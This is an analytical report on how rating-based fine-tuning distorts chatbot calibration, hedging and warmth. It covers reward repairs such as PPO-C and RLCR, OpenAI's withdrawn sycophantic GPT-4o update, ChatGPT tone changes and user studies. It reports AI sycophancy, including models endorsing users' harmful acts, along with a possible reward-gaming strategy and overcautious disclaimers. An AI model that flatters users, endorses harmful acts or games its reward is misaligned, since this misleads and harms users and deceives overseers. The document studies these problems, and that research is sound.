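Averaging the base and tuned weights is a weak test of what training destroyed, because the base weights would restore some calibration even if the tuned model had kept none. The experiment does show that one set of weights can hold a good part of both the calibration and the tuned skills, so the loss is not an unavoidable result of learning those skills. It doesn't show whether ratings caused the loss, because Hu and colleagues use "instruction tuning" for all training after pretraining.

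### More training on questions with known answers

Often only the finished chat model is available. Xiao and colleagues therefore trained the tuned models further, on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, OpenBookQA and the medical exam set MedMCQA. In the basic version of their method, calibration-aware fine-tuning, the loss is $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is the letter of the correct answer. This is the logarithmic score again, so a model that puts 99% on a wrong letter incurs a large loss.

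The table gives ECE for the tuned model, for the same model with a fitted temperature, and after the extra fine-tuning.

| Model | Same sources as training | ARC-Challenge (unseen) |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.195, 0.113, 0.024 | 0.121, 0.068, 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142, 0.060, 0.038 | 0.085, 0.022, 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156, 0.067, 0.054 | 0.133, 0.116, 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201, 0.080, 0.065 | 0.132, 0.099, 0.042 |

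Fine-tuning had the lowest calibration error on familiar sources in all four models. On the unseen questions, its error was clearly lowest for OLMo 2 and Mistral, but temperature scaling did as well or better for Tulu and Vicuna. The ranking also depends on the version of ECE. These figures cover only the option the model chose. When Xiao and colleagues scored every option separately, temperature scaling had lower error than fine-tuning on the familiar sources in all four models.

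Accuracy on the familiar sources rose by only one to four points, so the models didn't need to learn much new material to become better calibrated. This fits a distorted confidence scale better than lost knowledge. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the training supplied correct answers and Xiao and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would show whether confidence had become more informative or merely lower.

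They also offer a theory of when such a repair is free. Among all the models that a given architecture can express, take those with an ECE of zero, and let $a^*$ be the highest accuracy any of them reaches. A model whose accuracy is below $a^*$ is in the "calibratable regime", where it could become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. A model above $a^*$ is in the "non-calibratable regime", where some error must remain. For any accuracy $a$, they prove that some model exists with

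$$\text{ECE} \le 2\,|a^* - a|$$

If $a^*$ were 60%, for instance, some model with 70% accuracy would have an ECE of at most 0.20.

The claim about the second regime is true by definition, since $a^*$ is the best accuracy available at zero calibration error. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to compute $a^*$ for a real transformer. The limit applies only to what the weights can express, since separate software could still report the same confidence for every answer and achieve a top-choice ECE of zero.

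The experiments show a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. When the loss also covered the text of the questions, accuracy on the familiar sources rose to about 90%, but calibration was poor. Training on a calibration penalty alone gave an ECE near zero, but accuracy was 25%, the level expected from guessing. Combining the two raised Tulu's accuracy from 62% to 83%, with an ECE of 0.090, but this version was no more accurate than the basic version on ARC-Challenge.

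### Correcting the reward for stated confidence

Leng and colleagues had found that reward models favour a high confidence score whatever the answer's quality, and they proposed two repairs. PPO-M retrains the reward model before PPO begins. It takes each pair of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, attaches a random high or low confidence score to each, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(y_w,\text{high}) - r(y_w,\text{low})\big) - \log\sigma\big(r(y_l,\text{low}) - r(y_l,\text{high})\big)$$

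The first term trains the reward model to score high confidence above low confidence on preferred answers, and the second trains it to do the reverse on rejected ones. The method needs only the existing preferences, not answers labelled as correct, so it inherits the raters' errors wherever they preferred the wrong answer.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during training. Software strips the stated confidence $c$ (between 0 and 1) from the reply, scores the rest as $\hat r$, and compares this with a running average $\bar r$ of recent scores:

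$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(c - 0.5)$$

An answer one point above average earns 0.8 extra points if the model stated 90% confidence and loses 0.8 if it stated 10%. For an answer one point below average, the signs reverse.

This rewards confidence in the right direction, but it isn't a proper scoring rule. The adjustment is linear in $c$, so its expected value is highest at one end of the range. If an answer's expected score is even slightly above average, claiming 100% confidence maximizes the reward, and otherwise claiming 0% does. Training to the optimum would therefore give the model no incentive to report intermediate values such as 70%.

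PPO-M and PPO-C each lowered ECE relative to ordinary PPO on all six datasets, in both Llama and Mistral, when the models answered without reasoning first. The figures below are for Llama, in the order PPO, PPO-M, PPO-C.

| Dataset | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.884, 0.839, 0.803 | 0.50, 0.57, 0.53 |
| SciQ | 0.068, 0.027, 0.032 | 0.65, 0.61, 0.59 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.173, 0.121, 0.046 | 0.58, 0.56, 0.58 |
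| TruthfulQA | 0.425, 0.399, 0.349 | 0.54, 0.58, 0.49 |
| Object counting | 0.508, 0.479, 0.441 | 0.50, 0.52, 0.53 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.408, 0.385, 0.332 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.53 |

AUROC hardly improved, and on some datasets it fell. The models learned to state somewhat lower confidence overall, but they got little better at giving wrong answers lower confidence than right ones. On GSM8K, where the model got roughly one answer in ten right, its average stated confidence was about 99% after PPO and 91% after PPO-C (estimated by adding ECE to accuracy). The clearest example is Mistral on SciQ, where PPO-M lowered ECE to 0.011, which is nearly perfect, but AUROC was only 0.51. The model was right 89% of the time and stated about that much confidence whether it was right or wrong.

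Correcting the reward undid some of the inflation that the reward had caused, but these results show little sign that it uncovered hidden knowledge. The SFT models that Leng and colleagues started from also had poor AUROC, so there may have been little knowledge for PPO to obscure.

### A Brier term in the reward

*Beyond Binary Rewards* replaces the rater with a check of the answer. Its method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model reason, answer, analyse its own uncertainty and then state a confidence $q$. The reward is one point for a correct answer minus the Brier penalty:

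$$R = \mathbf{1}_{\text{correct}} - (q - \mathbf{1}_{\text{correct}})^2$$

One might worry that a model would give deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence, which earn a perfect Brier score. The expected reward rules this out. For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, it is

$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The best report is $q = p$, which gives an average reward of $p^2$. Since this grows with $p$, the model does best by picking the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true probability. The logarithmic score is also proper, but it would not work here because its penalties have no upper limit. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, reported honestly, would get $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average, which is less than the 0 for an answer that is certain to be wrong and reported with zero confidence.

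One copy of the Qwen2.5-7B base model was trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, with some of the relevant paragraphs removed so that the model often lacked the facts it needed. Another copy was trained on 15,000 mathematics problems. Each cell gives accuracy, AUROC and ECE.

| Test | Base model | RLVR | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 39.7%, 0.54, 0.53 | 63.0%, 0.50, 0.37 | 62.1%, 0.69, 0.03 |
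| Six datasets unseen in HotpotQA training | 53.3%, 0.54, 0.40 | 53.9%, 0.50, 0.46 | 56.2%, 0.68, 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 56.1%, 0.56, 0.39 | 72.9%, 0.47, 0.26 | 72.7%, 0.67, 0.10 |
| Five datasets unseen in mathematics training | 47.8%, 0.53, 0.45 | 52.5%, 0.52, 0.49 | 50.9%, 0.60, 0.25 |

Here AUROC rose as ECE fell, so the stated confidence became more informative. Part of the gain carried over to unseen datasets, though the average error there was still large, at 0.21 to 0.25. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. A short round of SFT before the mathematics training improved calibration further but cut accuracy on the unseen datasets to 43.8%, below the base model's.

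A further comparison separates the effect of the reward from that of the prompt. When the RLVR model was given the same instruction to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without that analysis. Better prompting was therefore not enough to calibrate the RLVR model's stated confidence, and training was needed to connect that confidence to the useful information in the model's token probabilities.

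But RLCR didn't restore calibration that ratings had removed. The base model's stated confidence was already poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.53, and the experiment involved no raters. The result shows that reinforcement learning can teach a model to state calibrated confidence if the reward includes calibration. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same combination of correctness and Brier score, and adds the model's confidence in its reasoning.

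### Forecasters and bots in summer 2026

Most of these experiments used small models and exam questions. Forecasting contests test much stronger systems on events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes the latest contest held by the forecasting website Metaculus, in which a team of ten professional forecasters competed against a team of the ten best bots.

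The professionals led the bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). They had led by 20 points a year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

A bot in this contest is a language model inside a scaffold, which is software that may search for news, run several prompts and combine the results. A model that could only answer with near-certainty would forecast badly, so the tie is evidence that modern fine-tuned models can be part of a system that gives sensible probabilities.

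These results are much weaker evidence about fine-tuning, because no bot competed alongside a copy of itself without rating-based training, which is the comparison we would need. After surveying the makers of bots from its fall 2025 tournament, Metaculus concluded that scaffolding made a much larger difference once everyone was using frontier models. Combining forecasts can also conceal overconfidence. If six bots forecast 95% and four forecast 5%, their average is a moderate 59%, even though each bot was nearly certain. Better knowledge of the news could also make up for poor calibration.

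A tie also doesn't mean that either side is well calibrated. As *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out, a perfect record of predicting whether the sun will rise is unimpressive, so a contest can only rank forecasters against each other.

### Hedging that nobody asks for

In all the calibration experiments described here, the confidence appeared either in probabilities that users don't see or in a reply to an explicit request. A temperature of 2.5 might lower the probability of "benign" from 97% to 80%, but the reply to the woman with the lung nodule would still read "This nodule is benign." Tian and colleagues told the models to give only a guess and a confidence, and Xiao and colleagues trained on single letters. RLCR puts its confidence in a labelled field after the answer. Leng and colleagues requested a score in a quarter of their single-turn training prompts, so the rest of the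 training neither rewarded nor penalized ordinary hedges.

Some of the studies tested open-ended chat, but only for quality. Models trained with PPO-M and PPO-C scored about as well as ordinary PPO models on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, two sets of chat prompts with AI judges. Xiao and colleagues found much the same for their fine-tuned models on similar tests. These scores show that the calibration methods didn't seriously reduce chat quality, but a judge that prefers confident prose could give the same score to a model that never hedges.

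None of these experiments has therefore shown that a repair restores unprompted hedging in ordinary conversation. Prompting might increase it, but Yona and colleagues found that models told to hedge often did so on answers they had high confidence in. Similarly, the prompt for grounding acts restored follow-up questions more readily than it restored good timing. A direct test would ask a repaired model everyday questions that don't mention confidence, identify the wrong answers, and measure whether its hedges fell on those answers more often than before the repair.

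## Released chatbots and their users

In April 2025 OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o partly on ratings from ChatGPT users, released it to everyone, and withdrew it within days because of its flattery. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode. OpenAI published a longer account on 2 May.

### The GPT-4o update

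OpenAI builds each ChatGPT update from many small adjustments, which staff usually test separately and then combine. The April update changed how the model used feedback from users, its memory of past conversations, and newer data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI still considers this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but concedes that users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", but doesn't say what that signal measured.

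Under the formula for the ideal trained model, changes that pass separate tests could do harm together. Suppose a flattering answer and a plain one are equally likely before training, the drift penalty has a weight of 0.1, and the existing rewards give the flattering answer 0.5 points less. The trained model then flatters less than 1% of the time. Now suppose three changes each move the scores by 0.2 points in favour of flattery. Any one of them raises the rate to about 5%, which a tester could easily miss. All three together put flattery 0.1 points ahead, and the model flatters 73% of the time. These numbers are invented, and fresher data may not act like a reward at all, but when the penalty is small, small changes in reward can cause large changes in behaviour.

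OpenAI's automated tests of the new model generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. The company judges such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users click thumbs-up for flattery, their ratings both train the model to flatter and make the trial look successful.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. Their hands-on testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy, however, and some of them were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had no sycophancy test that a model had to pass before release. It therefore had to weigh a few testers' unease against favourable numbers, and it relied on the numbers, a decision it has since called "the wrong call".

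The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's explanation is a judgement by people who know the system well, and the company calls it an "early assessment". Its account includes no comparison with an otherwise identical version trained without the thumbs reward, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. In its first statement, the company instead emphasised that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, and said it already used thumbs ratings in training. The change in April was presumably in how these ratings entered the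 reward.

Even so, the episode contrasts with the audits of preference data, in which people slightly favoured answers that sounded less warm. OpenAI describes the withdrawn model as "overly supportive but disingenuous", which suggests that its users' clicks favoured warmer-sounding answers. One possible reason for the difference is that many of the audited choices came from people comparing two answers side by side, often on technical questions, while a thumbs-up comes from someone reacting to a reply about their own life. OpenAI says it had underestimated how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

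### GPT-5 and the demand for warmth

Four months later, users made the opposite complaint. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced its earlier chat models with GPT-5 without warning, and ChatGPT's forum on Reddit filled with objections. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression, and said it had "this warmth and understanding that felt... human". Within three days of GPT-5's release, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised to bring GPT-4o back.

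The Decoder reported in *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* that OpenAI then made GPT-5 less formal because users found it too cold, and had it use phrases such as "good question" and "great start" more often. OpenAI said that its internal tests found no increase in flattery. But telling people that their questions are good comes close to flattery, so the result depends on how OpenAI defined flattery in those tests.

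The backlash is good evidence of unmet demand for warmth, since it made OpenAI reverse a product decision in three days, but it is poor evidence of how common that demand was. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, so 10,000 upvotes amount to one for every 70,000 users. Many of the complaints were also about broken workflows or the suspicion that OpenAI was sending questions to cheaper models.

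The episode also does not show that ratings had removed GPT-5's warmth, because the two models differed in far more than their ratings. OpenAI had said that GPT-5 was less sycophantic, so some of the coldness may have been a side effect of deliberately reducing flattery. GPT-4o, the model people missed, had also been trained on user feedback, yet it remained warm enough for people to grieve its loss.

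### ChatGPT's tone up to December 2026

OpenAI has kept adjusting the manner of its "Instant" models, the fast ones that most ChatGPT users get by default. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a dated log, is the source for most of the changes below. The source for the November change is the GPT-5.1 announcement, and the source for the June change is Gangwar (2026), *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to*.

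| Date | Model | Change, as OpenAI described it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant | Warmer by default, more conversational |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, better at adapting its tone |
| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats, less "overly declarative" phrasing |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers such as "If you want…" |
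| 5 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Shorter answers with the same warmth |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural, fewer long or bulleted answers |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | "More fun to talk to" |

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. In October, it rebuilt its Model Spec around five values and dropped most of its style rules, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave.

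OpenAI made the January change by editing the system prompt, without any training. Users can also set the level of warmth in a menu. If a few lines of instruction can raise or lower a model's warmth, training has not removed it, though it may have suppressed it.

Instructions can suppress a behaviour too. In December 2026 users complained that ChatGPT no longer addressed them by name unless they asked it to. In *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name*, Keverenge (2026) reports that OpenAI had instructed an earlier model to use names less often, admitted it had overcorrected, and began rolling out a fix. Users can't tell from the chatbot's replies alone whether it seems distant because it was fine-tuned on ratings or because it was instructed to be.

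The March update cut caveats that users disliked, much as the annotators disliked hedges, but these were mostly safety disclaimers. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) says that the changes respond to feedback from users, who had found the previous model overcautious and preachy. In one example, a user asks for help with the trajectory of a very long archery shot. GPT-5.2 Instant starts with what it can't help with, while GPT-5.3 Instant goes straight to asking about the arrow, the distance and the wind. Removing a disclaimer like that doesn't show whether the model still admits doubt about a fact, and cutting "overly declarative" phrasing could make the model sound less certain.

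OpenAI also removed reassurance that users had found "cringe", such as "Stop. Take a breath." Its example is a user who asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. GPT-5.2 Instant opens by telling them that they are not broken. GPT-5.3 Instant opens by saying that many people struggle with dating there and that "it's not usually because there's something wrong with them". The newer reply still reassures the user, but without assuming that they are upset.

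That seems an improvement for a person asking out of curiosity, but the woman terrified by her scan report might have welcomed a sentence about taking a breath. If OpenAI pools feedback from both kinds of user, the larger group will tend to determine the default, which is the averaging problem again. The same applies to the May update, after which the model asks "fewer unnecessary follow-up questions". OpenAI doesn't report how many useful questions the model also stopped asking.

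### Error rates and calibration in 2026

OpenAI measures the factual accuracy of its default chat models and publishes the results as reductions in "hallucinations", or invented facts. It compares GPT-5.3 Instant with earlier models, and GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant (*GPT‑5.5 Instant*, 2026).

| Internal test | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes questions, including medicine, law and finance | Hallucination rate down 26.8% with web search, 19.7% without | 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims |
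| Conversations that users had flagged for errors | Down 22.5% with web search, 9.6% without | 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims |

These gains are large and concern default chat, including real conversations, but the figures don't measure calibration. If the older model made 40 false claims on a set of medical questions and hedged 20 of them, a 52.5% reduction would leave 19. The number of false claims that reach the reader without a warning would then fall from 20 to 19 if the newer model hedged none of them, or to zero if it hedged them all. The published figures fit both cases. OpenAI also gives the change in the number of false claims, not in their share of all claims, so part of the reduction in GPT-5.5 Instant could come from its shorter answers, which contain fewer claims of any kind. Fewer errors can also lower a model's ECE without making its confidence more informative, as happened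 when OLMo 2 went through RLVR.

One of OpenAI's examples of GPT-5.5 Instant's progress contains a confident error. A user uploads a page of algebra and asks whether it looks okay. GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant both begin by stating that the work is correct, then put the user's answer back into the equation and find that it fails. GPT-5.3 Instant wrongly concludes that the equation has no solution, while GPT-5.5 Instant finds the slip and solves the equation. OpenAI prefers the GPT-5.5 Instant answer for this reason, but a student who stopped reading either answer after "Yes - this is correct" would hand in the same mistake.

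Calibration measurements for current frontier models are much harder to find. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's review found none in the published reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5. The closest independent tests from 2026 don't cover default chat, since Liu and Cohan's study of hedges used research datasets and the Metaculus bots were models inside extra software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report on two newer models, has sections on hallucinations, cases flagged by users, and mental health. How well the GPT-6 models' wording matches their accuracy in ordinary conversation remains an open question.

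### How people read an answer without a hedge

The harm from a missing hedge depends on how readers interpret its absence. Zhou and colleagues studied this with a trivia game in which an imaginary AI agent called Marvin answered questions about the capitals of little-known countries. Players chose to rely on Marvin or to look up the answer later.

In the first version, 25 people each saw 106 questions with only the opening words of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's". When Marvin hedged, they looked up the answer about 90% of the time. When Marvin made a plain statement, they relied on it nearly 90% of the time, about as often as when Marvin sounded certain. Users are therefore likely to read "This nodule is benign" as a confident claim, whether or not the chatbot assigns it a high probability.

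Three further groups of 25 played 50 rounds with complete answers and learned after each round whether they had chosen well. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so only the phrasing of the answers could help players finish with a score above zero.

For the first of these groups, Marvin was confident only when he was right and hedged only when he was wrong. Players made the right choice 97% of the time overall, and after about 20 rounds they followed his cues almost perfectly. For the second group, he gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. For the third, he hedged on five right answers instead. From round 21 his phrasing was reliable for everyone.

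| Marvin's behaviour in the first 20 rounds | Right choices, rounds 1–20 | Right choices, rounds 21–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Five confident wrong answers | 76% | 86% |
| Five hedged right answers | 66% | 98% |

Too much hedging did more damage at first than overconfidence, but players fully recovered only from the hedging. During the overconfident start, they relied on 81% of the confident answers, of which only 66% were right.

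Most of the later losses seem to come from players distrusting Marvin after five bad experiences. In the last 30 rounds, half the answers were confident and right, and half were hedged and wrong. Players in the overconfident game relied on about 9% of hedged answers. If that rate held to the end, relying on hedged answers would explain only four or five of the 14 points they lost. The rest would come from refusing roughly a fifth of the confident, correct answers.

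The groups were small, the players were all in the United States, and Zhou and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring fifth to screen out people who weren't trying. The players also got feedback after every round, which is unrealistic. Most people who ask a chatbot about a symptom don't find out within seconds whether it was right, so they may go on trusting an overconfident chatbot for much longer than these players did.

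### Advice that takes the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots approve of what their users have done. Earlier tests of sycophancy mostly check whether a chatbot will accept a false statement. Several of the study's researchers had also worked on the SocioT warmth scores.

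They first collected replies from 11 chat models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models' replies sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

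Three experiments with 2,405 people tested the effects of such replies. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either backed them or didn't. In the third, 800 people had an eight-round chat about a conflict from their own lives.

| Effect of a sycophantic reply | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | Up 62% and 43% | Up 25% |
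| Willingness to apologise or make amends | Down 28% and 21% | Down 10% |

Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats and in one of the imagined-dispute experiments, they also trusted the model more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. Many described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Each person saw only one kind of reply, so the results compare ratings between groups rather than choices between two answers. Thumbs-up ratings still record this sort of approval, and the results fit what happened in OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update.

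Cheng and colleagues suggest that training on immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic. They found that people reward sycophancy and that released models are sycophantic, but they didn't compare the 11 models with versions from before preference training. The sycophancy could partly come from other stages of training.

One of the experiments, with 804 people, also varied the tone, making half the replies warm and human-like and half neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt they were or on whether they wanted to make amends. The effect came from whether the reply approved of them. No other experiment with users separates warmth from sycophancy as clearly, and the result suggests that a kind reply can disagree with someone about as effectively as a cold one. This is compatible with the laboratory evidence that training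 a model to be warm can reduce accuracy, because that training could also change what the model said, while here the researchers fixed the content and changed only the style.

The study has no neutral condition. The researchers tried one and found people often took a neutral reply as approval, much as Marvin's players took an unhedged answer as certainty. A chatbot that avoids taking sides may therefore still leave users more convinced they were right.

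### Complaints, logs and controlled tests

The public record on released chatbots contains plenty of evidence about tone but very little about calibration, because users can only complain about what they notice. They notice a cold reply at once, and OpenAI received complaints about GPT-5's tone within hours. They rarely notice a missing hedge, because the answer simply reads as certain, and most never learn that it was wrong. Company logs have the same gap, since they record what the chatbot wrote but usually not whether it was true.

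Observing released chatbots is better than running experiments for detecting rare or slow harms. Suppose flattery leads to a disastrous decision in one conversation in 100,000. An experiment in which 2,405 people each have one conversation has about a 2% chance of including even one case. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users, so one conversation each would produce 12,000 cases a week. Users' attachment to GPT-4o also grew over months, during which the model could remember earlier chats, whereas the longest conversation in the *Science* experiments had eight rounds.

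Complaints and logs can't isolate a cause when several things change together, as they did in both the GPT-4o update and the switch to GPT-5. A company could isolate the effect of thumbs ratings by training two versions of a model that differ only in whether those ratings count towards the reward, and giving each to a random group of users. It couldn't use thumbs ratings to judge the results. It would have to check whether each version's hedges matched its accuracy on questions with known answers, and ask the users some weeks later whether the advice had turned out well.

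## Whether a task that needs suppressed behaviour is a training-deployment mismatch

A hospital that wants a chatbot to explain scan reports will probably start from a released chat model, which may express too little uncertainty and warmth for the job. The term "training-deployment mismatch" could refer to at least four different faults here, and a fix for one can be useless for another. For example, new ratings from patients would help if the original raters had never seen a message from a frightened patient, but not if people in general reward certainty that they can't check.

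### Four kinds of mismatch

Training has a mix of prompts, $p(x)$, and a standard for answers, $p(g \mid x, y)$, where $g$ is the verdict that answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is good. The standard is the chance that a competent judge would reach that verdict. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) similarly sorts changes in data by which of two such factors changes.

In covariate shift, the mix of prompts changes to $q(x)$ but the standard for a good answer stays the same. For example, InstructGPT's raters saw few chat requests, while the hospital's chatbot would get anxious questions about nodules. In concept shift, the standard changes, so the same prompt deserves a different answer. A hospital might forbid its chatbot to interpret scans, though an ordinary user would welcome an interpretation. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest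 kind for any system that learns from data, because no system can be robust to arbitrary changes in what counts as right.

For a chatbot, which of these two faults occurs depends on what the prompt contains. A model can't follow a rule that exists only in a policy document, but if the hospital writes the rule into the system prompt, $x$ changes, and a model that follows instructions well may meet the new standard. Putting the context in the prompt turns a change of standard into a shift in inputs, which is easier to handle.

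A reward can also be wrong from the start, ranking answers differently from the standard even on the training prompts. The model would then fail even if nothing changed between training and use. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) calls a broader family of such problems "objective mismatch". The reward model, the language model and the final tests are each measured differently, and success on one doesn't guarantee success on the next. Developers tend to assume that a rising reward means a better model, though reward models typically match at most 60% to 75% of held-out human comparisons. DPO ties the reward directly to the language model, but developers still have to choose suitable preference data and tests.

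Lambert and Calandra use "objective mismatch" both for reward models that overvalue useless phrases and for preference data that don't match the end users, so the term doesn't identify the fault in the hospital's case. They also list hedging and self-doubt among ChatGPT's symptoms of too much RLHF, which is the opposite of the complaint here. Both complaints can be right if training leaves hedges in the wrong places.

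The remaining candidate is underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training setting. One of their examples is a simple epidemic model, in which early case counts determine only the growth rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. A disease with $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ initially spreads as fast as one with $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$. In the standard equations, however, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and under 5% at the peak of the second. Early data can't distinguish between them, so the forecast depends on arbitrary choices such as the starting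 values used in fitting.

The same could happen to hedging if raters rarely saw two answers that differed in how much doubt they expressed. A model that hedges well would then get the same average reward as one that hedges badly, and the developer could end up with either by chance.

D'Amour and colleagues also explain how to recognise underspecification. Copies of a model should differ if training leaves the behaviour open, but should all show the same defect if training and use conflict. They built 1,000 versions of a genetic score for eye pressure, each using different but nearly interchangeable genetic markers. The versions did about equally well on British participants but varied far more on a "non-British" group, and results in one group barely predicted results in the other (a rank correlation of 0.135). For a chatbot, the equivalent test would repeat the preference training with several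 random seeds and check whether the copies hedge on their wrong answers at different rates.

The evidence so far fits a conflict better than underspecification. The timing of grounding acts got worse in every comparison between an SFT model and a preference-trained version, whereas chance alone would have produced some improvements. The drift penalty should also limit underspecification, because it preserves the starting model's behaviour where changing it wouldn't affect the reward.

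### Three answers

The strongest argument for calling the hospital's problem a mismatch is that developers collect ratings from people who aren't in the patients' position. A contractor judges a reply to somebody else's question, feels no fear about the result and never learns what happened next. People's preference for warmth also seems to vary with the setting, and to be stronger when they want emotional support. On this view, fine-tuning on ratings is a sound method but the ratings came from the wrong people, so the hospital should collect them from patients.

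However, gathering ratings in the setting of use doesn't guarantee a good result, as OpenAI found with its flattering update to GPT-4o.

The opposing view is that the objective was faulty all along. In the audits, both annotators and reward models gave lower scores to hedges on ordinary questions, with no patients involved. If the hospital's patients asked the same questions the raters had seen, the chatbot would still sound too sure. Engineers who treat this as a training-deployment mismatch will therefore look for a difference between the two settings when the fault is present in both. Training on patients' ratings could make the problem worse, because patients are less able than most raters to spot an error about a scan.

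This argument is much stronger for uncertainty than for warmth. Calling a rating faulty requires a standard other than the rating itself. Stated confidence can be checked against whether the answer is right, but there is no such check for warmth. For example, if most people asking for a unit conversion prefer a plain reply, they are not making a mistake.

A third view is that the answer depends on elicitation, meaning what a developer or user can get from the model with a suitable prompt. On this view, a suppressed behaviour is a mismatch only if no prompt can recover it. If one paragraph in the system prompt brings it back, its absence by default is a product choice, since every chatbot needs some default manner and none suits both a cook and a frightened patient. OpenAI lets ChatGPT users set the level of warmth in a menu, and RLHF models can often give usable confidence figures when asked.

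This view is useful in practice, since writing a prompt takes far less work than retraining. But Lambert and Calandra treat a tuned model's need for prompts such as "take a deep breath" as a sign that its training and tests are misaligned. Prompts also tend to restore how often a behaviour occurs more readily than when it occurs, as happened with follow-up questions. And the test can't prove that a behaviour is lost, because a better prompt might still restore it.

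A default that leaves out hedges can reasonably be a product choice for the hospital and a defect for the woman who pastes her report into a general chatbot. The hospital's engineers write the prompt, and they can add instructions and test them for weeks. The woman writes her own prompt but doesn't know that a hedge is missing, so she has no reason to ask for one.

### A two-by-two test

A small experiment could separate most of these explanations. A researcher would write pairs of answers to questions that the evidence leaves in doubt, with the two answers identical except that one admits the doubt. Half the pairs would answer ordinary training prompts, and half would answer patients' messages. Raters like those who supplied the original ratings would judge every pair, and so would a panel of clinicians who look up what turned out to be true.

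The table shows how often the hedged answer might win under four explanations. The percentages are invented.

| What makes the difference | Ordinary prompts, original raters | Ordinary prompts, clinicians | Patients' messages, original raters | Patients' messages, clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the prompts | 45% | 45% | 75% | 75% |
| Only the scorer | 45% | 75% | 45% | 75% |
| Both together | 45% | 45% | 45% | 75% |
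| Neither | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

If only the prompts matter, the original raters value doubt when they see a patient's message, and the hospital's problem is a shift in inputs. Collecting more such prompts and having the same raters judge the answers should fix it. If only the raters matter, collecting more patients' messages would not help without new raters. If both matter, the original raters are adequate for ordinary work but misjudge medical questions, so the hospital needs both new prompts and new raters.

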